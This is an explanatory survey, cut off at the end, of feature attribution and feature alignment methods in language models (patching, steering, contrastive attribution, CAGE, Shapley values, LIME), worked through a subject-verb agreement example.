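# Feature attribution and feature alignment in language models: how the methods work and how they are tested

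## Language models, their features, and the two questions asked of them

Feature attribution and feature alignment are two ways of explaining what a language model computes. A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, or of the model's internal state, by how much it contributed to a prediction. In feature alignment, researchers pair some part of the internal state with a variable that people can interpret, such as "the subject is plural", and claim that the two play the same role. "Alignment" here means this matching, not whether an AI system acts in agreement with human values.

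After "The keys next to the counter", a competent model of English gives "are" a higher probability than "is". After "The key next to the counter", it gives "is" the higher probability. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate number agreement, a long-standing test case in the field. A model cannot follow the agreement rule by matching the verb to the nearest noun. In the first fragment, the nearest noun is the singular "counter", but the verb has to agree with "keys", which is separated from it by four words.

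### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split without regard to grammar. In the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of small open models built for research, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" splits into "up" and "holds" (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). "Keys" is a single token with no separate plural ending, so the model has to learn from its training text that the word is plural.

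Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. From there on the model keeps one such list for every token position and revises it layer by layer. The list at a given position and layer is the hidden vector. In pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, the hidden vector has 2,048 entries and there are 16 layers. Each layer adds two contributions:

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

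Here a comes from attention and m from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the hidden vector into a longer list of numbers (8,192 in pythia-1b), applies a nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result back to the hidden vector's length (2,048 in pythia-1b). The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

Information moves between positions only through attention. An attention head (pythia-1b has eight in each layer) computes three short vectors for every position, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a raw score. The head rescales these scores into weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted sum of the values. A position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left.

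The model predicts the verb from the hidden vector at "counter", the last token. That vector starts out as the embedding of a singular noun, so any information about the plural subject has to reach it from "keys" through attention.

After the last layer the model multiplies this hidden vector by a final matrix, which yields one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: the probability of a token is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. That sum cancels in a comparison of two tokens, which gives

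logit("are") − logit("is") = ln [ p("are") / p("is") ]

This difference is the target score for the example, the number that an explanation has to account for. A positive difference means the model gives the plural verb a higher probability, and a value of 3 makes "are" about 20 times as probable as "is". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured the same quantity on 192 sentence pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", always as the correct verb minus the wrong one. Its average in the fully trained pythia-1b was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of the correct verb.

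### What each question asks

Attribution gives each word, or each internal feature, a score for how much it contributed to the preference for "are". With invented numbers, an attribution for a target score of 3 might give +2.8 to "keys", −0.4 to "counter" and +0.6 to the other four words together. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses φᵢ(x) for the score of the i-th part of an input x and γₖ(x) for the score of the k-th component inside the model, and treats the two as the same problem applied to different objects. It adds a third kind, attribution to training examples, which concerns how the training data shaped the model.

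Such a list would show that "keys" matters but not why. The reason could be that the word is plural, or it could be something peculiar to that word. Alignment addresses this question. It starts from the hypothesis that a variable v is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and that the verb depends on v. The claim is that some feature inside the model does what v does. According to Sutter and colleagues, such a feature has an input side, which determines its value on a given text, and an output side, which determines how that value affects the prediction. A feature that is high for every plural subject but has no effect on the verb meets only half of the claim, as does a feature that can change the verb but does not vary with the subject.

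### What can count as a feature

Both questions need a unit to speak about, and researchers use several.

| Unit | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One piece of the input text | "keys" |
| Neuron | One entry in the MLP's longer list | A neuron with high values on plural subjects |
| Direction | A fixed vector d; its dot product with the hidden vector h gives the amount of the feature | One number that is high for "keys" and low for "key" |
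| Subspace | Several directions taken together | Number and person of the subject, side by side |
| SAE feature | One direction from a large learned dictionary | A "plural noun" feature |

There is little reason to expect each neuron in a network to have a single meaning, although neurons look like the natural choice because they are already part of the network. Solinsky and Pakhomov illustrate this with a model whose hidden vector has three entries. A 1 in the first entry stands for "noun", a 1 in the second for "singular" and a 1 in the third for "animal". The same model could store "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" as (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" as (6, −2.5, 1), and its outputs would stay the same as long as the next weight matrix were adjusted to match. A singular animal noun would then have the vector (8, 1.5, 7), the sum of the three, and no entry could be interpreted on its own. A neuron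 that responds to several unrelated things is usually called polysemantic. They cite one in an image classifier that responds to lipstick and to wild boars.

The argument applies fully to the hidden vector, where the model only adds and multiplies by matrices. It is weaker for the neurons inside the MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes those axes special. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces the model's behaviour on number agreement. Sets drawn from the MLP's inner neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets drawn from the entries of the MLP's output, and with a better selection method, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to account for the behaviour. Earlier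 work had mostly judged neurons by the MLP's output, which made them look worse than they are. However, the 200 neurons need not each have a clear meaning, and Arora and colleagues concede that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden vector h as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In the version that Solinsky and Pakhomov describe, and up to the sign of a bias term, it computes

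z = TopK(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The matrix Wₑ encodes h into a list z that is dozens of times longer than h. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W_d holds one direction per entry of z. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the directions for the kept entries, each multiplied by its entry's value. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ.

For example, suppose h is (1.2, 1.7) and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and there are no bias terms. The dot products are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. With k = 1, only the third, the largest, is kept, so ĥ = 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.248, 1.664). One feature now represents the two entries of h, with a remainder of (−0.048, 0.036). The dictionary can hold more directions than h has entries because only a few are active at a time.

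On real models this yields features that people can often name. In Pythia-70m, the smallest model that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied, one feature in the first layer marks plural nouns in general, another marks plural nouns for animate things, and a third, in the embeddings, seems to be specific to human plurals such as "children". The last two suggest that the model's categories need not match those of standard grammar. A small reconstruction error does not prove that the dictionary has found the units the model uses, and Solinsky and Pakhomov say that this remains a matter of human judgement. Arora and colleagues add that the unreconstructed remainder can carry information that no feature explains. They also note that SAEs are prone to splitting, where one concept is divided among several features, and to absorption, where a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover.

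### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Researchers find out what a feature does by changing it. They run the model, overwrite an internal value, let the model finish its computation and read off the target score. Three operations follow this pattern, and they differ in the replacement value they use.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs or to its value on another input. Yao and colleagues ablated 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries information from the subject to the last token, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there. Setting all of these to their average values reduced the preference for the correct verb by 78 per cent, from 3.48 to 0.76.

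Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. The model runs on the base input, and the source input supplies the new value. With "The keys next to the counter" as base and "The key next to the counter" as source, the test is whether the patched model switches to "is". When Yao and colleagues patched the same neurons and head, the score fell from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject in the text would have lowered it to −3.48, so the patch produced 83 per cent of the full change (5.77 out of 6.96).

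Patching can also compare units of different sizes. The attention head in this set outputs 256 numbers per position, and patching all of them produced 68 per cent of the full change. Patching a single direction within that output, which Yao and colleagues had trained for the purpose, produced 71 per cent. The remaining 255 dimensions contributed almost nothing, so for this head a single direction is a better unit than the whole output.

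Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that many people use "activation patching" for any overwriting of internal values, including ablation, and that "interchange intervention" is a narrower term for patching in values from another input. They also give the usual reason for preferring values from another input, which is that the model produces those values on some text, whereas it may never produce a zero in that place.

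Steering changes a model's output by adding to a feature or rescaling it. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fifty questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied one neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, this alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

Steering a model's output with a feature does not show that the model normally uses the feature that way. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example in Pythia-70m, using fragments like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Raising one SAE feature at the last token pushed the model strongly and consistently towards plural verbs. But the feature's ordinary values followed the grammatical number of "managers", the wrong noun for this verb, so they concluded that the model does not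 use the feature for this kind of agreement at all.

"The subject is plural", present or absent, is probably a better candidate for alignment than a variable with two equal values. In their experiments, removing a plural feature from a noun made the model treat it as singular more easily than adding the feature made a singular noun plural, and the "singular" features they found were less effective. They take this as a sign that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and they report similar results in two larger models. Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in neurons. The subject neurons in their set have high values on plural nouns, but about the same values on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns.

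### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

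The agreement example shows that an explanation can seem right to people and still be wrong about the model. Yao and colleagues also tested versions of the Pythia models saved early in training. After 256 and 512 training steps, these models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. Given "The key next to the counter", such a model would choose "is". A heat map that highlights "key" would fit the rules of English grammar, but it would be false because the model would also choose "is" after "keys".

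Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more troubling hypothetical system, which highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting has no connection to how the system reached its answers. The fact that an explanation helps users is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. Human approval is not evidence either, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation does harm when someone relies on it to match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who mistakes a plausible explanation of a reoffending prediction for the actual reasons behind it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*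 (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

This risk is especially high for explanations that language models write about themselves. A chatbot asked why it wrote "are" will probably cite the plural subject, but that reply is also generated text and could be the same whatever computation produced the verb. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on such self-explanations has put too much weight on how plausible they sound, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system and chooses the wrong treatment.

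Probably no method can be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a critic can find those inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a given set of similar inputs, rather than simply ask whether it is faithful.

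## What an attribution score has to specify

Before researchers can test whether an attribution is faithful, they have to know what it means. "The word 'keys' contributed +2.8" leaves open which number the 2.8 is a share of, which other words could have received a share, and whether the rest of the text stayed the same. *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) names five choices behind every such statement and calls a complete set of them an attribution contract.

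| Choice | Meaning | For the "keys" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number that the method divides up | logit("are") − logit("is") |
| Held fixed | Text that stays in the input but cannot receive credit | Nothing |
| Output | What the explanation is about | The next word, "are" |
| Process | How the model produces text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The six words of the fragment |

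Nguyen's argument starts with classifiers, which make one prediction from one input, so it is usually obvious what to explain and what can receive credit. A language model that writes a text makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Anyone who wants an attribution therefore has to choose which prediction to explain and whether the tokens the model wrote earlier can receive credit, since neither the model nor the text determines this. The same method gives different scores for different choices, so nobody can interpret a score without knowing which choices were made. Nguyen concludes that researchers should evaluate a method only in combination with a contract.

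This is hard to dispute. Nguyen also makes the empirical claim that many disagreements about attribution come from unstated contracts rather than from the methods, but worked examples are not enough to establish it. The list of five choices also omits the reference input, the "absent" state against which many methods measure a contribution. Two methods can match on all five choices and still give different scores because one replaces "keys" with "key" and the other replaces it with a blank.

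The process matters most for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In Nguyen's example, such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "city" in an early round and later changes it to "Paris". One can then ask which round committed the model to "Paris", a question that would make no sense for a left-to-right model. To answer it, one can score each round by how much disturbing it lowers the log-probability of the final output.

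### "Are", or "are" rather than "is"

Changing only the score can reverse an explanation. In this invented example, the logit of "are" is 5, the logit of "is" is 2, and the words contribute to them as follows:

| Word | Contribution to logit("are") | Contribution to logit("is") | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | +1.0 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| "counter" | +2.5 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| The other four words | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
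| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

"Counter" contributes most to the logit of "are", because a verb is likely to follow a noun. But it raises the logit of "is" slightly more, so it counts against "are" when the two verbs are compared. A heat map would therefore highlight "counter" for the logit of "are" but "keys" for the difference between the two logits.

Log-probability is another common score. If a word's only effect is to add the same amount to every logit, it gets credit for the logit of "are" but none for its log-probability, because the softmax cancels that amount. The log-probability in effect compares "are" with the whole vocabulary rather than with one alternative, as the logit difference does.

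Contrastive attribution explains the difference between a model's scores for two possible next words. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced it for language models. In one example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. The contrastive method attributed the choice of "barking" over "crying" to "dog", and the choice of "barking" over "walking" to "stop".

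They adapted three methods. The simplest erases a word and measures the change. If q(y | x) is the model's output for the token y given the input x, and x without word i is the same input with that word's embedding set to zero, the contrastive score of word i is

[q("are" | x) − q("are" | x without i)] − [q("is" | x) − q("is" | x without i)]

This is the word's score for "are" minus its score for "is", as in the last column of the table. The same subtraction works for gradient × input, which multiplies a word's embedding by the output's sensitivity to that embedding. It does not work for the third method, which gives only the size of the gradient, because subtracting the sizes of two gradients does not generally give the size of the difference between them.

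Yin and Neubig tested the scores on sentence pairs for 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, including subject-verb agreement. In each pair, they marked the word that determines which form is grammatical. Contrastive scores generally picked out this word better than ordinary scores did, and for most methods the advantage grew with the word's distance from the prediction. However, matching this word is evidence about the model only if the model follows the grammar, which the early Pythia models did not.

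They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Explanations raised the students' accuracy slightly, from 61.4 per cent without one to 64.0 per cent with gradient × input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, which is probably when people most want an explanation, accuracy with the contrastive version was about 52 per cent, close to chance.

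A contrastive explanation also needs a suitable alternative token, and outside grammar there may not be one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks for instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative that would return the model to a correct path. They also required a logit difference above 1, to ensure that the model clearly preferred the wrong token. Only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded such a pair. A looser standard would admit more pairs, but the alternative token might not correct the answer. Even for the pairs that met the stricter standard, they found the attributions informative only in some cases.

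### Credit for words the model wrote itself

Suppose a user asks for "a sentence about my keys" and the model has so far written "The keys next to the counter". The next word is "are", but "keys" now occurs twice, once in the prompt and once in the model's own text. An attribution method may well assign most of the credit to the second occurrence. That can be a correct account of the next-token prediction, but it does not show that the user's words were unimportant, since the model might not have written "keys" without them.

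Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy and describes how it could mislead someone debugging a summary that contains a name not in the source document. An attribution for that name gives most of the credit to the words just before it in the summary and little to the document. These scores only concern what made the name likely as the next token, so they do not show that the document played no part in the error, even though that is the obvious reading. Finding out what in the document contributed requires explaining the log-probability of the invented name, with the summary up to that point held fixed and credit restricted to the document.

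An attribution score has to specify which words can receive credit, because this choice can greatly change the result. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier words can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". If the French words stay in place but cannot receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

The same approach can cover a longer stretch of text. The usual score is then a sum of log-probabilities,

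F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and the sum runs over the tokens to be explained. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a recent method for reasoning models, is unusually explicit about its contract. It compares the original prompt with one in which selected tokens have the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, scores the same stored response in both cases, and divides the change in F among the prompt tokens so that their signed scores add up to it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the sum for a whole response but makes punctuation and formatting marks ineligible, so that credit goes only to words with meaning.

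If the sum covers the whole response, fixing the text loses nothing, because the term for the model's "keys" includes the effect of the user's "keys" on it. A sum that covers only "are" leaves out that term, along with any influence the prompt had through the earlier text. This is a serious gap for models that reason at length before they answer, because much of the prompt's effect on the answer may pass through the reasoning.

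### Tracing influence back to the prompt

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a procedure intended to recover this influence. CAGE builds a graph that connects tokens, unlike the attribution graphs that other researchers build from a model's internal features. The procedure has four steps.

1. For every token in the response, an existing attribution method scores all earlier tokens, both in the prompt and in the response.
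2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each token's list of scores by its total, which leaves shares that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the shares along every path that leads from the token of interest back to the prompt, and adds up the products.
4. It reports the totals for the prompt tokens. If the output to explain has several tokens, it adds their totals together.

In the example, suppose that 70 per cent of the credit for "are" goes to the generated "keys", 10 per cent to the user's "keys" and 20 per cent to the rest of the prompt. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the credit for the generated "keys" goes to the user's "keys" and 10 per cent to the rest of the prompt. This leaves out the other generated words for simplicity. The user's "keys" then receives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the rest of the prompt receives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. The usual alternative, which Walker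 and Ewetz call row attribution, counts only the direct shares of 0.1 and 0.2 and discards the 0.7 that went to the generated "keys", so it would rank the rest of the prompt above the user's "keys".

For longer texts, let A be the table of shares, with one row for each token that receives an explanation and one column for each token that receives credit. The rows for prompt tokens contain only zeros. The total influence is

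Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers paths with one token in between, and so on. The series ends because every path runs backwards through the text.

Multiplying shares does not reflect why a token mattered. If the user had asked for a sentence about "my key collection", the singular "key" could have prompted the model to write "keys", and CAGE would then give "key" credit for the plural verb. Dropping negative scores also removes evidence against the output, such as the −0.4 for "counter". Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not an account of the model's internal computation. They drop negative scores and divide by the total because signed or unscaled values can grow out of control or cancel each other as they pass along the graph. In a check on 100 inputs with Qwen 3 8B, these restrictions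 clearly helped when the scores came from replacing sentences. When the scores came from attention and gradients, results were slightly better without the division, so the case for dividing is less general than they suggest.

They compared CAGE with row attribution on two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B) and two Qwen 3 models (4B and 8B), using three kinds of prompt:

- Facts, where the task is to list three of nine given claims.
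- Math, a set of word problems with irrelevant sentences added.
- MorehopQA, which has questions that require several steps of reasoning over a passage.

Five methods supplied the initial scores. Three of them (plain sentence replacement, context length probing and ReAGent) replace parts of the text. The other two are integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one, and a combination of integrated gradients with attention weights.

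CAGE's main reported result is an average gain of 40 per cent, and a maximum of 134 per cent, in attribution coverage, which Walker and Ewetz measured only on Math. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal portion of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the gains varied widely by method. With plain sentence replacement and ReAGent, coverage rose by 53 to 134 per cent. With the other three methods, the change ranged from a loss of about 6 per cent to a gain of 24 per cent. Coverage also depends on a human judgement of which sentences should matter, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

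The other two measures, RISE and MAS, are deletion metrics. They replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and track how the probability of the original output falls. If it falls quickly, the top-ranked sentences were important for that output. CAGE scored better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11 per cent on MorehopQA and Facts and 16 per cent on Math. This is better evidence that CAGE ranks prompt sentences well. The metrics test only this ranking, so they do not show that the influence took the paths in the graph.

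### Words, phrases and sentences

The eligible features can also be larger or smaller pieces of the same text. Some tokens are only pieces of words, and some meanings belong to a whole phrase. Larger units also take less computation, since six words give 64 combinations of present and absent words to try, but three phrases give only eight.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units themselves. The tool removes different combinations of the chosen segments to estimate each segment's Shapley value, which is its average effect across such combinations. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who does not eat raw meat, and it correctly answered no. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones, but these also contained other information. When the user split them into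 phrases such as "signature and only dish", the phrases that mattered received the credit, and a fidelity score based on removing and restoring segments rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Ten people then used the tool to make explanations, and four others, all with a background in machine learning, compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods. They preferred the human-made version 64 per cent of the time. They preferred MExGen, which starts with large units and splits the most important one, 28 per cent of the time, and PartitionSHAP 8 per cent. With four judges, this is weak evidence even of what people prefer, and a preferred explanation may not be faithful. Someone who expects the model to rely on "only dish" may isolate that phrase and overlook a less sensible reason elsewhere in the text. The fidelity score is meant to guard against this, but Boyle and colleagues concede that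 it is partly circular, because the tool computes both the explanation and the score by removing text.

A coarse unit can hide opposing contributions. If "next to the" contributes +0.4 to the preference for "are" and "counter" contributes −0.4, the phrase "next to the counter" gets a score of zero, which hides the fact that the nearest noun favours the singular. A single score for the whole fragment would not show whether the model had used the subject.

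The method for calculating a larger unit's score also matters, because two "sentence scores" can measure different things. For integrated gradients, Walker and Ewetz average the token scores within each sentence, so one decisive word in a long sentence can count for less than several minor ones in a short sentence. For plain sentence replacement, they replace the whole sentence at once and measure the effect, which captures interactions between its words that an average of separate scores may miss.

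Some methods give credit only to certain kinds of word. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which considers only content words such as nouns and verbs. It removes some of them, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and lets the model write a new response. The score is the similarity in meaning between this response and a chosen target, which can be the original response, a reference text or a single word such as "woman". ConceptX therefore changes the output being measured as well as the unit that gets credit. It measures what the model would write instead, whereas DeltaTrace measures how likely the original wording remains.

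Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tended to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token. Part of this advantage comes from ConceptX's design, which keeps words like "you" and "a" out of the top places.

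Excluding small words is a problem when one of them carries the meaning. In a test on film reviews, Amara and colleagues removed the word that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. For Gemma-3-4B, the change was 0.333 with TokenSHAP and at most 0.297 with ConceptX. They explain the difference by the model's reliance on words like "not" and "without". For Mistral-7B, ConceptX did slightly better, with 0.253 against TokenSHAP's 0.236. Number agreement can also depend on a small word. In "These sheep", only "These" marks the subject as plural, so a method that considers only content words could not attribute the prediction "are" to it.

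## Attribution by removing or replacing parts of the input

The most direct way to measure how much "keys" contributes to "are" is to remove the word and run the model again. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works on any model that reports probabilities and, less precisely, on models that return only text.

Below, v(S) is the target score when only the words in the set S are present, and N is the full set of n words.

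### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and records the drop in the target score:

sᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing one word at a time from a text of n words takes n + 1 model runs, one for the full text and one for each removed word. Yin and Neubig's erasure score applies this method to the difference between the model's outputs for two tokens.

Leave-one-out fails when either of two parts of the text is enough to produce the output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt in which an ordinary sentence and an instruction planted by an attacker both supply the release date of a television season. If either is removed, the model can still get the date from the other, so both may score close to zero.

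The Shapley value avoids this by measuring what a word adds to every possible combination of the other words:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. If the words are added in random order, the first bracket is the probability that the words added before i are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding word i. An exact calculation needs a model run for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets, which is about 3 × 10²⁹ runs for 98 sentences.

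The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the four conditions that single it out, on the assumption that v is zero when no words are present:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two words that always add the same amount get the same score.
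- Dummy: a word that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The proof that no other formula meets all four conditions uses a function u_T for each set of words T, equal to 1 if every word in T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy condition gives words outside T a score of zero for u_T, and symmetry and efficiency give the words in T equal shares of 1. Every v is a weighted sum of these functions, so additivity determines the scores for v.

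LIME takes a statistical approach. It removes random groups of words, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results by minimizing

Σ π(z) [ v(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not, and π(z) sets how much each shortened text counts. The λ term pushes small weights to zero. The fitted weight wᵢ is word i's score. The user chooses how many times to run the model, usually hundreds.

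### Two words that can replace each other, and two that need each other

Two small functions show how the methods differ. Each takes two words, with x = 1 if a word is present and x = 0 if it is absent. The input is (1,1) and the reference input is (0,0).

| Words present | p = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | q = x₁·x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

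For p, either word is enough to make the output 1, so removing one leaves the output unchanged and leave-one-out gives (0, 0). For q, both words are necessary, so removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0 and leave-one-out gives (1, 1). The total to explain is 1 in both cases, but the scores add up to 0 for p and 2 for q.

The Shapley value is (½, ½) for both functions. With p, whichever word arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. With q, the second to arrive adds 1. The proof above gives the same result. Since p is u₁ + u₂ − u₁₂, word 1 gets 1 + 0 − ½ = ½, and q is u₁₂, which gives each word ½. The square in q makes no difference because the methods only set x₂ to 0 or 1. It would matter for a method that also uses values in between, such as integrated gradients.

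LIME also gives (½, ½) in both cases if it weights all four texts equally and omits the λ term. But its linear model is off by ¼ on each text, because no linear model can represent "either" or "both" exactly.

| Method | Runs for n words | p | q | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | What changes if only this word goes? |
| Shapley value | 2ⁿ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | What is this word's share of the total? |
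| LIME | Chosen by the user | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | Which weights best predict the effect of random removals? |

Leave-one-out tests whether deleting one sentence would prevent a bad answer, and its zeros for p are correct for that purpose. Shapley values divide the whole effect among the words, but they do not show whether the words were alternatives or depended on each other. A word can score ½ whether removing it alone would change nothing, as in p, or remove the whole effect, as in q, so the score is not the share of the effect that would disappear without that word.

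### Sampling and grouping

The way to estimate Shapley values with the least computation is to draw random orderings of the words, add the words one at a time in each order, and average how much each word changes the model's output. For an input of n words, each ordering takes about n runs of the model. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

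KernelSHAP instead treats the problem as a regression like LIME's, with the weights

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. With six words, a text that keeps one word or five counts six times as much as a text that keeps three. The fit must also match the model exactly on the empty and the full text. As Sarpong and Commey explain, a regression over all the texts with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values, and a sample of texts gives an approximation. The choice of weights matters once there are more than two words. If an output needs all three words of a text, each has a Shapley value of ⅓, but a regression with equal weights gives each only ¼.

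Grouping words into larger units, as CafGa does, saves even more, at the price of a single score for each group.

### What "removed" means for text

A number can be set to zero, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent, and researchers use several substitutes.

- **Deletion.** Without "keys", the example becomes "The next to the counter", which is not grammatical, and every later word moves one place to the left. Deleting whole sentences does less damage.
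- **A mask token.** This keeps the other words in place. Models such as BERT learn by filling in masked words and so have a suitable token. Most left-to-right models do not, and a researcher has to borrow another token, as DeltaTrace does with the end-of-sequence token.
- **A zero embedding.** This also preserves positions, but it corresponds to no token in the vocabulary.
- **A plausible replacement.** ReAGent takes replacement words from a second language model, so the text remains readable.

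With the first three, the score may change because the text has become strange, not because the word's information is gone. Perturbed inputs that differ from the training data also cause problems when testing attribution methods. Plausible replacements reduce this problem but make the score depend on which words the second model proposes. If it replaces "keys" with "books", the verb should stay plural and "keys" seems unimportant, but if it proposes "phone", the verb should become singular and "keys" seems important. The score therefore needs to be averaged over many replacements.

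It also matters whether the replacements take account of the words that remain. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions of v(S), where f is the model's score, x_S stands for the words that stay, and X is a random text:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], where the missing words are drawn without regard to the words that stay.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], where the missing words are drawn from texts that contain the words that stay.

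Suppose the text begins "These keys", and the model's score is 1 if the noun is plural and 0 if singular. The model ignores "These". Suppose also that half of all texts have a plural subject and that the first two words always agree in number.

| Words kept | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| "These" | ½ | 1 |
| "keys" | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are 0 for "These" and ½ for "keys", which matches how the model works. The conditional values are ¼ for each word, because "These" gets credit for showing that the noun is plural, even though the model doesn't use "These".

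The interventional definition breaks the dependence between the words, so it is better for finding out what the model uses. But it runs the model on combinations like "These key", which hardly ever occur in ordinary text. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends the interventional version for almost all purposes. They cite another that prefers the conditional version for risk management, because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can produce implausibly large scores. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but words in a sentence almost never are. A replacement model that reads the surrounding text, as in ReAGent, comes closer to the conditional definition.

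### From an answer back to its sources

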